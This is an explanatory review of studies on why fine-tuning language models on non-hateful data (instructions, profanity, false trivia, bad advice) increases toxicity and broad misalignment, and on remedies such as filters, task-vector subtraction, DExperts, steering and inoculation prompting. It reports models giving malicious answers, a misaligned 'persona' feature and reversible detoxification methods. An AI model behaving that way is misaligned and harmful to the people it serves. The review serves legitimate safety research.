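When a model writes more hate speech after training on hateful posts, the hatred may explain only part of the increase. Researchers have also made models more toxic by training them on ordinary instructions and on wrong answers to trivia questions. In another experiment, a model trained on factual text full of swear words gave a few malicious answers to harmless questions. These experiments serve as controls because they indicate how much toxicity can rise without hateful text.

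### Ordinary instructions

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 requests and answers from the software company Databricks. The dataset includes tasks such as answering questions, generating text and summarising, and is not meant to contain anything toxic. They trained each model for one epoch with LoRA.

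The models then continued 2,400 prompts. A thousand were random *RealToxicityPrompts*, another thousand had scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity, and 100 each were about race, gender, age and religion. The researchers always took the most probable next token, stopped after 50 tokens and scored the output with the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, which detects attacks on groups. The table shows the share of continuations that scored above 0.5. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

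| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | n/a | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | n/a | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models wrote more hate speech after training on Dolly. Instruction tuning had cut Gemma-2-2B's rate of hate speech by nine tenths, and a single pass through Dolly reversed most of that reduction. Gemma-2B ended with a rate well above its base model's.

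Llama 2's toxicity rate barely changed. The paper's table shows a fall from 6.3% to 5.8%, but its text gives a fall of 0.1 percentage points. The rates for the separate sets of prompts combine to 5.8%, so the table is probably right. With 2,400 prompts, each overall rate is uncertain by about 1 percentage point, so the change could be chance whichever figure is correct.

The overall rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 1.1% to 10.0% on the severely toxic prompts and from 0.2% to 1.4% on the random ones. Greedy decoding may have hidden small increases.

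The results for individual identities are much less certain. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. Llama 2's rate on gender prompts rose from 7% before instruction tuning to 15% after, which could easily be noise. Pooling the four sets gives 400 prompts per model and reduces the uncertainty. On the pooled prompts, training on Dolly raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 0.5% to 7.5% and Phi-3-mini's from 3.3% to 9.8%. The pooled changes in the two Llama models are small enough to be chance.

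A study that trains an instruction-tuned model on hateful posts therefore needs a second copy trained on a similar amount of harmless text. If hateful posts raised Gemma-2-2B's rate to 10%, training on Dolly instead might have produced more than half of that rise. The GPT-2 experiments by Gehman and Ilharco do not have this particular problem, because GPT-2 is a base model with no instruction tuning to lose.

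### Forgetting, or learning a new way to answer

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes and a prediction for each. If the models forget their safety training, their toxicity rates should return to those of their base models. If they learn something from Dolly itself, models trained on it should all end up with similar rates.

The reported figures allow a rough test of the two predictions. The six rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards, so the models became more alike. But the base models were also fairly similar, which makes the predictions hard to tell apart. Gemma-2B and Llama 2 are the most useful cases because Gemma-2B ended 3.8 percentage points above its base model's rate and Llama 2 ended 3.4 points below its own. Forgetting alone explains neither result, though two models are too few to settle the question.

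The models may have learned from Dolly to respond briefly and directly to any prompt, including a hostile half-sentence that they would previously have declined to continue. They cannot have copied hate speech from Dolly, because the dataset is not hateful.

Making a model refuse less is not enough to make it hateful. Hawkins and colleagues also tested twelve models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online, including two that their makers had altered to refuse less. The toxicity rate was 10.0% for the altered Llama 2, compared with 6.3% for the official version, but only 0.8% for the altered Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.6%. The makers may have used different methods, and their documentation does not explain the difference. The rate also rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a version of Gemma-2B for customer support, which had no obvious reason to become more hateful.

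Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning makes models less safe regardless of what the training data contains. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on Dolly, with its safety-related questions removed, and on Alpaca, a similar dataset. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests and measured the share each one carried out. Fine-tuning on either dataset raised that share substantially in both models.

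For the control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but used answers written by the Llama model itself. Training on these made the model only slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests. This fits the gradient formula, because a model's own output matches its predictions on average, so training on it should change the model little. The result suggests that the main cause was unfamiliar answers, rather than side effects of LoRA or of storing the weights at lower precision.

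Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 are the names Meta and Mistral use for their base models. A base model often fails to carry out a harmful request because it does not treat the text as a request. If these were base models, part of the increase would come from learning to follow instructions and would have nothing to do with safety training.

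Models that complied with harmful requests more often did not always write more toxic text. Among responses that complied with requests for hate speech, average Perspective scores rose clearly in Mistral after training on Dolly but changed little in Llama. When asked for insults to use on a relative, the Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 but still counted as compliance. Mistral produced a list of insults that scored 0.90.

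The toxicity scores also need careful interpretation. When asked to attack Asian students, the fine-tuned Llama model once generated a reply scolding the user for being xenophobic, and another time generated one calling the students enemies of the nation. Perspective scored the scolding 0.55 and the attack 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 would count both as toxic.

### Swearing without hostility

A 2025 forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes an attempt to isolate the effect of swearing. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

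The experimenter asked Llama 3.1 8B about random Wikipedia topics and had another model rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then checked each rewritten answer and rejected it if it was hostile to the reader, insulted people or places, added speculation, or contained offensive remarks about a culture or ethnic group. About 2,000 answers passed both checks, and the experimenter found a sample of 30 satisfactory. The experimenter trained one copy of the instruction-tuned Llama model on these answers and a control copy on the original, polite ones.

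Both copies then answered the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study, such as what the model would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. The copy trained on profanity answered like a person who swears a lot. It replied grumpily to a bored user and demanded details before offering to help. As ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. One of its answers to the wish question was an unredacted FBI file about the rock band The Doors. Its answers were also less coherent than before the training.

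A few answers were harmful. In one, the model asked the user to track down a woman who had left, described her in degrading sexual terms and demanded to know where she lived. The screening was meant to exclude that kind of hostility, so the model probably already associated it with heavy swearing. The experimenter read the 75 answers that the automatic judge had rated worst and found far fewer clearly malicious ones than the ratings suggested. The control copy produced no malicious answers.

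The automatic judge, a language model, rated how well each answer matched human values, from 0 to 100. It gave 10 to a harmless but profane description of a seed vault. The experimenter switched to a different judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. The new judge still gave 0 to the grumbling reply to the bored user, the wish for the FBI file and the demand to find the woman. Anyone who relied on the ratings alone would conclude that training on profanity had made the model thoroughly malicious.

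The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that training on swearing changed the model's manner a great deal and produced some hostility that was absent from the control. It does not give a rate of hate speech, because the experimenter did not count attacks on groups or use a toxicity classifier. It also covers only one small model, and the experimenter did most of the reading, with relatives checking ten of the decisions.

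*There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a follow-up by the same experimenter, compared the internal changes in several misaligned models and found that they formed distinct clusters. A reader objected that the differences could be noise, since models trained on the same data with different random seeds can vary a lot. Most of the datasets did have only one training run, but two groups had independently used the same medical dataset, and the changes in their two models were nearly identical. A later draft, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, extends the comparison to six models and again reports several independent directions instead of a shared one.

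Other harmless but unusual data have had mixed effects. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, J Bostock fine-tuned a GPT model on harmless answers about excrement, and the model then produced harmful output on other subjects. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tried a different kind of harmless but unusual data and found no such effect, so unusual data are probably not enough on their own to cause it.

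### Wrong answers to trivia questions

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 false answers to trivia questions. They gave the models 150 provocative prompts about subjects such as religion and gender equality. For each prompt, they generated ten responses, scored them for toxicity with Perspective and kept the highest score. The average of these highest scores rose from 0.18 to 0.26 in GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 in Gemini.

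These averages are expected maximum toxicity with ten samples. The researchers scored the prompt and response together as one text, so a provocative question can affect the score more when the answer is only a few words than when it is long and careful. The fine-tuned models' published answers are mostly a single short sentence, so part of the rise could come from shorter answers.

The general toxicity score may also have missed much of the change. All eight responses that the paper prints from the fine-tuned models are prejudiced. They include claims that men are superior to women and that gay parents are less intelligent than straight ones, yet only three scored above 0.5. The responses are written in plain, polite sentences, and Perspective tends to miss hostility phrased that way.

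*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports in an appendix how the effect varied with the amount of training data. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on between 10 and 1,000 false trivia answers. The copy trained on 800 had the highest mean toxicity score, 0.24, which does not mean that 24% of its responses were toxic. The appendix gives no score for the original model. If the test was the same as in the 2025 paper, the rise was about 0.06, less than that paper found with only 100 false answers. This suggests that more data added little extra toxicity, or that the tests differed.

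The effect was far larger on a broader measure. The 2026 study trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 false answers, then had a language model judge the harmfulness of their responses to prompts about stereotypes, insults, crime and other subjects. Average harmfulness, again using the worst of ten responses, rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on insecure code raised it to 0.39. The judge counted dangerous advice and help with crimes as well as prejudice, so most of this increase may be unrelated to hate speech.

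False answers differ from Dolly's because the model already assigns a higher probability to the right answer. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether this conflict affects misalignment. They wrote wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness and trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Across all four subjects, the more strongly the original model's probabilities had favoured the correct answer, the more misalignment there was after training.

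They also trained the model to accept false versions of 12 recent events. One dataset came from instructing a model to assert the false version, and another described a world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The most misaligned copies stated the falsehood while an internal probe still rated the truth as more likely. Training on the true versions left misalignment at its normal level.

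The content filter Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-event dataset, although it detected openly harmful medical and financial advice well. *Knowingly Wrong* measures misalignment in general and does not count hate speech, so its results cannot show whether the same conflict makes models produce it.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained each copy of the model on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and all the copies became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

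To compare the models' internal states, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations x at one layer as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its weight f is how active that feature is. Almost all the weights are zero for any given token, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

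Wang and colleagues measured each feature's average activity on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most. They then tested each one by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. OpenAI named the most effective one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds most to speech by morally dubious characters, and OpenAI's examples include a war criminal, a villain from fan fiction and a misogynist. In conversations it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions, particularly those in which the user asks the model to play a character.

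One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and some of them are more likely than others to give bad advice. Training the model to give bad advice therefore makes it more likely to imitate those characters, including their other behaviour. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, provide some direct evidence. After OpenAI rewarded them for wrong answers, they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in those steps.

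The feature's name can mislead. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. This definition is much broader than hate speech and may exclude a simple insult. The words the feature promotes most include "killing", "executions" and "assault", whereas the toxic vectors Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 mostly promoted swear words and insults. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, calls the same feature the "misaligned persona", which is a better description.

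The feature already responds to bigoted speech, so training on hateful posts would plausibly activate it too. But the form of the training text may matter as much as its content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on a forum archive could therefore teach a model to write hateful posts without making it malicious when it answers questions.

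Later papers disagree about how well the word "persona" fits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports OpenAI's account. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it identifies a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad advice share. Removing these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result does not show that the misalignment can be separated from learning the advice.

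*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some misaligned models describe themselves as harmful, while others give harmful answers but still describe themselves as aligned. The second pattern is odd if the model has adopted a single, consistent villain persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Such damage could explain why the profanity-trained Llama model was both rude and incoherent, but nobody has tested that model for it.

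### Separating the explanations

Fine-tuning on text that is not hateful could make a model more toxic in three ways. It may weaken the suppression of toxic text learned in instruction tuning. It may make the model more likely to adopt a hostile persona. Or it may only make swear words more common, and once the model has written one, it continues the way texts with swearing usually do.

The last of these can have a large effect even if nothing else about the model changes. The probability of a harmful answer is

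P(harm) = P(swearing) × P(harm | swearing) + P(no swearing) × P(harm | no swearing)

Suppose a model swears in 1% of its answers, and that 10% of the answers with swearing are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the others. The overall rate of harm is then about 0.2%. If fine-tuning raises swearing to 90% of answers without changing how often either kind of answer is harmful, the overall rate rises to 9%, about 45 times as high. These numbers are invented, but the experimenter who trained Llama on profanity noticed that unmodified models also gave misaligned answers when prompted to swear.

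Swear words cannot explain the effect of training on false trivia or Dolly, because neither is meant to teach swearing. A loss of suppression is a poor explanation for the effect of training on wrong answers. OpenAI repeated its bad-advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and so had little suppression to lose. That version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

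For Dolly, lost suppression is still the most natural explanation, although Gemma-2B's overshoot suggests that it is incomplete. The persona account explains less here, since there is no reason to expect helpful answers about everyday subjects to favour a villainous persona. OpenAI's good-advice control does not necessarily show that harmless data are safe, because GPT-4o wrote the advice itself, so the control resembles Fraser and colleagues' training on a model's own answers. When Wang and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it became slightly incoherent and misaligned within five to ten training steps.

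Swearing is the case where all three explanations are still possible. The following tests on the profanity-trained Llama model and the instruction-tuned model it started from would help separate the explanations.

| Test | Lost suppression | Hostile persona | Swear words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the base model on the same profane answers | little extra harm | more harm | more harm |
| Block swear words in the fine-tuned model's output | harm remains | harm remains | harm mostly disappears |
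| Have the original model continue a fine-tuned answer from its first swear word | little harm | less harm than in the fine-tuned model | as much harm as in the fine-tuned model |
| Measure the persona feature before the answer begins | no change | more active | no change |

Blocking a word means setting its logit so low that the softmax gives it a probability of zero. The post on profanity proposes the third test, which doesn't isolate the effect of the swear word, because the tone of the rest of a profane answer's opening could also lead the original model to imitate a hostile character. Replacing the swear word with a mild one and leaving the rest of the opening unchanged would show how much the word itself contributes.

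Each test also needs several training runs, because a difference of a few percentage points between two runs could easily be chance. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs carried out between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the random seed.

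## Reversing or limiting the shift

Anyone who still has a model's original weights can undo fine-tuning by restoring them. With LoRA, that means deleting one small file. Other remedies are for cases where the original model was already toxic, or where the fine-tuning also taught something worth keeping. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on ordinary models such as GPT-2 rather than on models fine-tuned on abusive text. The results show how much the remedies can reduce an ordinary model's toxicity, but they are only indirect evidence about repairing a model that has learned to write hate speech.

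### Banned words and clean text

The simplest remedy is a banned-word filter, which blocks every listed word while the model writes. The softmax then shares out the probability those words had among the rest:

P′(w) = P(w) / (1 − mass(L)), for every word w that is not on the list L

If a banned word consists of several tokens, the filter blocks only the token that would complete it.

Suppose a model gives a slur a probability of 0.10 and "thieves" a probability of 0.15 after "Ruritanians are". Blocking the slur raises the probability of "thieves" to 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17. The sentence is still likely to be hostile, and an attack in ordinary words has become slightly more probable.

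Gehman and colleagues compared such a filter with domain-adaptive pretraining on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents. They also tried attribute conditioning, which trains the model on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, then puts the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. A fourth method, vocabulary shifting, raises each token's logit according to how closely the token is associated with non-toxic text. The table gives GPT-2's toxicity probability with each method.

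| Remedy | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Banned-word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Training on the least toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The filter stopped GPT-2 from writing any listed word, yet the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. If every prompt carried the same risk, the rate per continuation would have fallen from 2.6% to 2.2% with the filter and to 1.0% with clean training. Most of what Perspective flagged evidently did not depend on the listed words. The remaining flagged text could include politely worded hatred, but also mild insults, unlisted swear words, or sexual and violent passages in ordinary language.

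Training on clean text can change the probabilities of ordinary words too, including those that lead up to an insult, but it works slowly on words that are already rare. In the earlier toy example, ten steps on an offensive corpus raised a swear word's probability from 0.020 to 0.237. If the model then trains on text with no offensive words, ten steps bring the probability down to 0.037, and getting back to 0.020 takes about twenty. The gradient on the logit of an absent word equals the word's current probability, so each step lowers the logit less as the word becomes rarer.

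### Subtracting a toxic model

Ilharco and colleagues made their toxic versions of GPT-2 in order to subtract them. If θ stands for all of a model's weights, the task vector τ is the change that fine-tuning made:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

λ sets how far to move, and the researchers chose it using held-out data. In GPT-2 Large, subtracting the toxic task vector cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments cut toxic outputs to 1.8%, with a perplexity of 17.2. Each rate comes from 1,000 texts, so the two methods produced 8 and 18 toxic texts, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

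They also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible. The loss has no upper limit, so the model can keep raising it by getting worse at language in general. Toxic outputs fell to zero, but perplexity exceeded ten billion. Although no text crossed the toxicity threshold, Detoxify still gave the output an average score of 0.45.

The same subtraction is possible on logits instead of weights. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic comments, as an "anti-expert", and another on 1.4 million non-toxic comments, as an "expert". All three models process the text so far, and their logits combine to give the next token:

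new probabilities = softmax(u + α(u⁺ − u⁻))

Here u, u⁺ and u⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the strength, usually 2. This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescaling. The original model can also serve as the expert, which gives u − α(u⁻ − u). Subtracting a task vector would have exactly this effect if logits changed in proportion to weights.

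The toy numbers show what an anti-expert suppresses. Here it has learned the offensive corpus perfectly, and the original model serves as the expert.

| | Neutral word | Swear word | Slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Anti-expert | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Combined, α = 2 | 0.9997 | 0.00007 | 0.0002 |

The swear word becomes about 290 times less probable and the slur about 47 times, because training increased the anti-expert's swearing more than its use of slurs. An accusing word that the anti-expert uses no more often than the original model does would lose far less probability. An anti-expert trained on rude comments should therefore be better at removing rudeness than polite attacks on groups.

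Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They measured the fluency of the generated text by its perplexity under a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Training on the least toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
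| Expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Training on clean web text helped much less here than in Gehman's test of the smallest GPT-2, although both teams selected the documents the same way. PPLM had seemed the best method in Gehman's comparison, but when Liu and colleagues adapted it to the larger model, it left the toxicity probability almost unchanged at 0.518. A remedy's success on one version of GPT-2 is evidently a poor predictor of its success on another.

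After three minutes of fine-tuning on only about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, DExperts matched GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the test, which had a toxicity probability of 0.217. DExperts also reduced the toxicity probability of a small version of GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI provided only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Human raters saw a smaller difference, probably because most single continuations from either model are harmless. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged the reverse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also be used to generate hateful text, since reversing the sign of α favours the anti-expert.

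Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the smallest GPT-2. DExperts cut toxic outputs from 4.2% to zero on *RealToxicityPrompts*, but 1.5% of outputs still scored as toxic on prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of implicit hate. They call this a robustness gap, but the evidence for one is weak because they did not run GPT-2 on ToxiGen without DExperts. The true rate of hateful continuations could also be close to zero or several times 1.5%, because in the audit described earlier Perspective flagged 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen statements and missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

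The replication also reports that DExperts took 2.0 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, which the researchers attribute to harder prompts. But they had also raised the length limit from 20 tokens to 30, which by itself would raise the time to 3.0 seconds.

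### Which remedies reduce attacks on groups

Neither Ilharco's results nor the main DExperts results separate swearing from attacks on groups. Schick and colleagues do, in a test of self-debiasing, a method that needs no second model. It puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before the prompt and looks for words that become more probable:

Δ(w) = P(w | prompt) − P(w | description and prompt)

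If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the word's original probability by e^(λΔ). It only rescales the other words. If a description of swearing raises a swear word's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, Δ is −0.04. Before rescaling, a λ of 10 leaves the word with 67% of its original probability, and a λ of 100 leaves it with 2%.

*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* applies the same penalty but replaces the description with a model fine-tuned on toxic text, and penalises any word that that model makes more probable. Both papers use the 1,225 prompts that led all the standard models in Gehman's study to write something highly toxic. The table shows the share of continuations that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective.

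| Model and remedy | Profanity | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | 53.5% | 18.2% |
| Banned-word filter | 34.8% | 14.3% |
| Training on 10,000 clean documents | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| **GPT-2 Small** | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| Penalty from a toxic fine-tune | 22.5% | 8.6% |
| Training on the least toxic 5% of documents | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean training plus a toxic penalty | 3.6% | 2.8% |

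Every remedy lowered both the profanity and identity attack scores. The word filter cut profanity by 35% and identity attacks by 21%, as expected from a list of mostly obscenities and some slurs. Self-debiasing and training on clean text each reduced the two scores by more similar proportions. Combining training on clean text with the toxic penalty reduced profanity by 88% and identity attacks by 76%.

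Training on clean text appears to have a weak effect in the upper half of the table and a strong one in the lower half. The amount of text is a likely reason, since the smaller model was trained on about 720 megabytes, though the models and decoding methods also differed. Using more text seems to matter more than using only the cleanest. Training GPT-2 Small on the least toxic 2% of documents left profanity at 11.8%, compared with 7.9% after training on the least toxic 5%.

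Human raters confirmed the pattern for self-debiasing on 100 of the prompts. They found profanity in 37.3% of continuations before and 20.3% after, and identity attacks in 19.3% before and 9.0% after. The raters' figures were lower than Perspective's, but both fell by about half. The other rows depend on Perspective alone, and its identity score also rises with harmless mentions of a group. A remedy could lower that score just by making a model stop writing about gay people or Muslims.

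### Steering and 4chan data in pretraining

Steering, which OpenAI used to strengthen or weaken its persona feature, can also reduce toxicity. One form, inference-time intervention, acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. *CausalDetox* gives the operation for a head with output z as

z ← z + ασv

where v is the average difference between the head's output on non-toxic and toxic text, σ is how much the output normally varies in that direction, and α is the strength. The shift in z changes the logits further on.

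Steering works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for other things, because moving the model along it changes those things too. Li and colleagues suspected that models trained on heavily filtered text have this problem. They first trained tiny networks on artificial sequences with more features than the networks had internal dimensions. Features that were rare in the data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the rare features were made more common.

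This led them to add 4chan posts to Olmo-1B's pretraining data, which made the unsteered models more toxic. They then tried several remedies on every version of the model. They steered 30 attention heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and separately tried supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data and DPO on general preference data. In the table, toxicity is the average Perspective score from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Each cell lists the model trained without 4chan data first, then the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

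| Remedy | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
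| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after every remedy. The benefit of the 4chan data was large with DPO and very small with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

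The same steering strength raised prediction loss more in the 4chan model than in the clean one. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% rise in perplexity. It is therefore fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model then lost its advantage. Its toxicity was 14.3 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model's was 13.3 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still less toxic at these settings, with 8.2 against 19.8. It also keeps its advantage with DPO, since loss after DPO was almost the same in both models. DPO's effect may not last, however, because DPO leaves the vectors that promote toxic words nearly intact and even harmless fine-tuning can bring toxicity back.

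ToxiGen's prompts are about minority groups, so the larger gain there could mean fewer attacks on groups. The general toxicity score cannot confirm this, because it misses most implicit hate.

The experiment is small by current standards. Olmo-1B has about a billion parameters, each version was trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and each setting had two training runs. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic data by experiment rather than copy the 10%. Repeating the test with the same amount of harmless forum text would show whether the benefit comes from the abuse or from the informal language. The posts were also mixed with far more ordinary text during pretraining, so the result gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning a finished model on hate speech will make it easier to detoxify.

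*CausalDetox*, another recent paper, tries to choose attention heads better by estimating whether toxicity would appear with a head's signal and disappear without it. The method can also compute a separate steering direction for each input from the most similar examples. On data that included paraphrases from ToxiGen and another collection of implicit hate, it reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the comparison methods. The gain is modest, but the test is relevant to attacks on groups because much of the text contains no slurs.

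### Naming the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting limits the shift during fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The method is meant for data that teach a model something useful along with something bad.

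One of their tests used replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's opinions. They selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 pairs of posts and replies. For the inoculated versions, the prompt asked for a reply that was, for instance, "very mean and disrespectful". They measured toxicity with the harassment score from OpenAI's moderation service.

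Four of the five inoculation prompts produced models with lower harassment scores than ordinary fine-tuning followed by a polite instruction at test time. More strongly worded prompts worked better. The unsuccessful prompt was a request for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", which describes the behaviour only indirectly. The successful prompts also made replies slightly more persuasive, though Wichers and colleagues suspect that the language model used as judge was biased towards civil replies.

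The gradient formula suggests why this works. If the prompt has already asked for abuse, the model expects abuse, so the gap between its prediction and the data is smaller and there is less to learn. Wichers and colleagues express the same idea for a whole behaviour:

increase without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The factor k measures how well training with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. The Reddit replies had an average harassment score of 0.362. Suppose k is 1 and the untrained model scores 0.30 when told to be mean and 0.05 otherwise. Training with the instruction would then add about 0.06 to the model's normal score, while ordinary training would add about 0.31. In the Reddit test, prompts that brought out more harassment before training tended to work better as inoculations, with a correlation of 0.69.

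The harassment score doesn't show whether swearing, attacks on groups or both declined. Results from the other tests suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. When the researchers trained a model on answers that flattered the user, instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers. An instruction that asks only for swearing might likewise leave attacks on groups untouched. The effect can also spread to traits the instruction doesn't name. Inoculating a model against playfulness stopped it from learning empathy, because playful answers tended to be empathetic as well. Researchers could test how this applies to hate speech by training separate copies with "use profanity" and "attack the group" in the prompt, then measuring how often each copy swears and how often it attacks groups.

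Preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model stops relying on the instruction. Applying the protection to clean Reddit data also made the model worse at following instructions in general. But the Reddit model did not become easier to misuse. It scored lower for harassment than the ordinary fine-tune even when asked to be mean.

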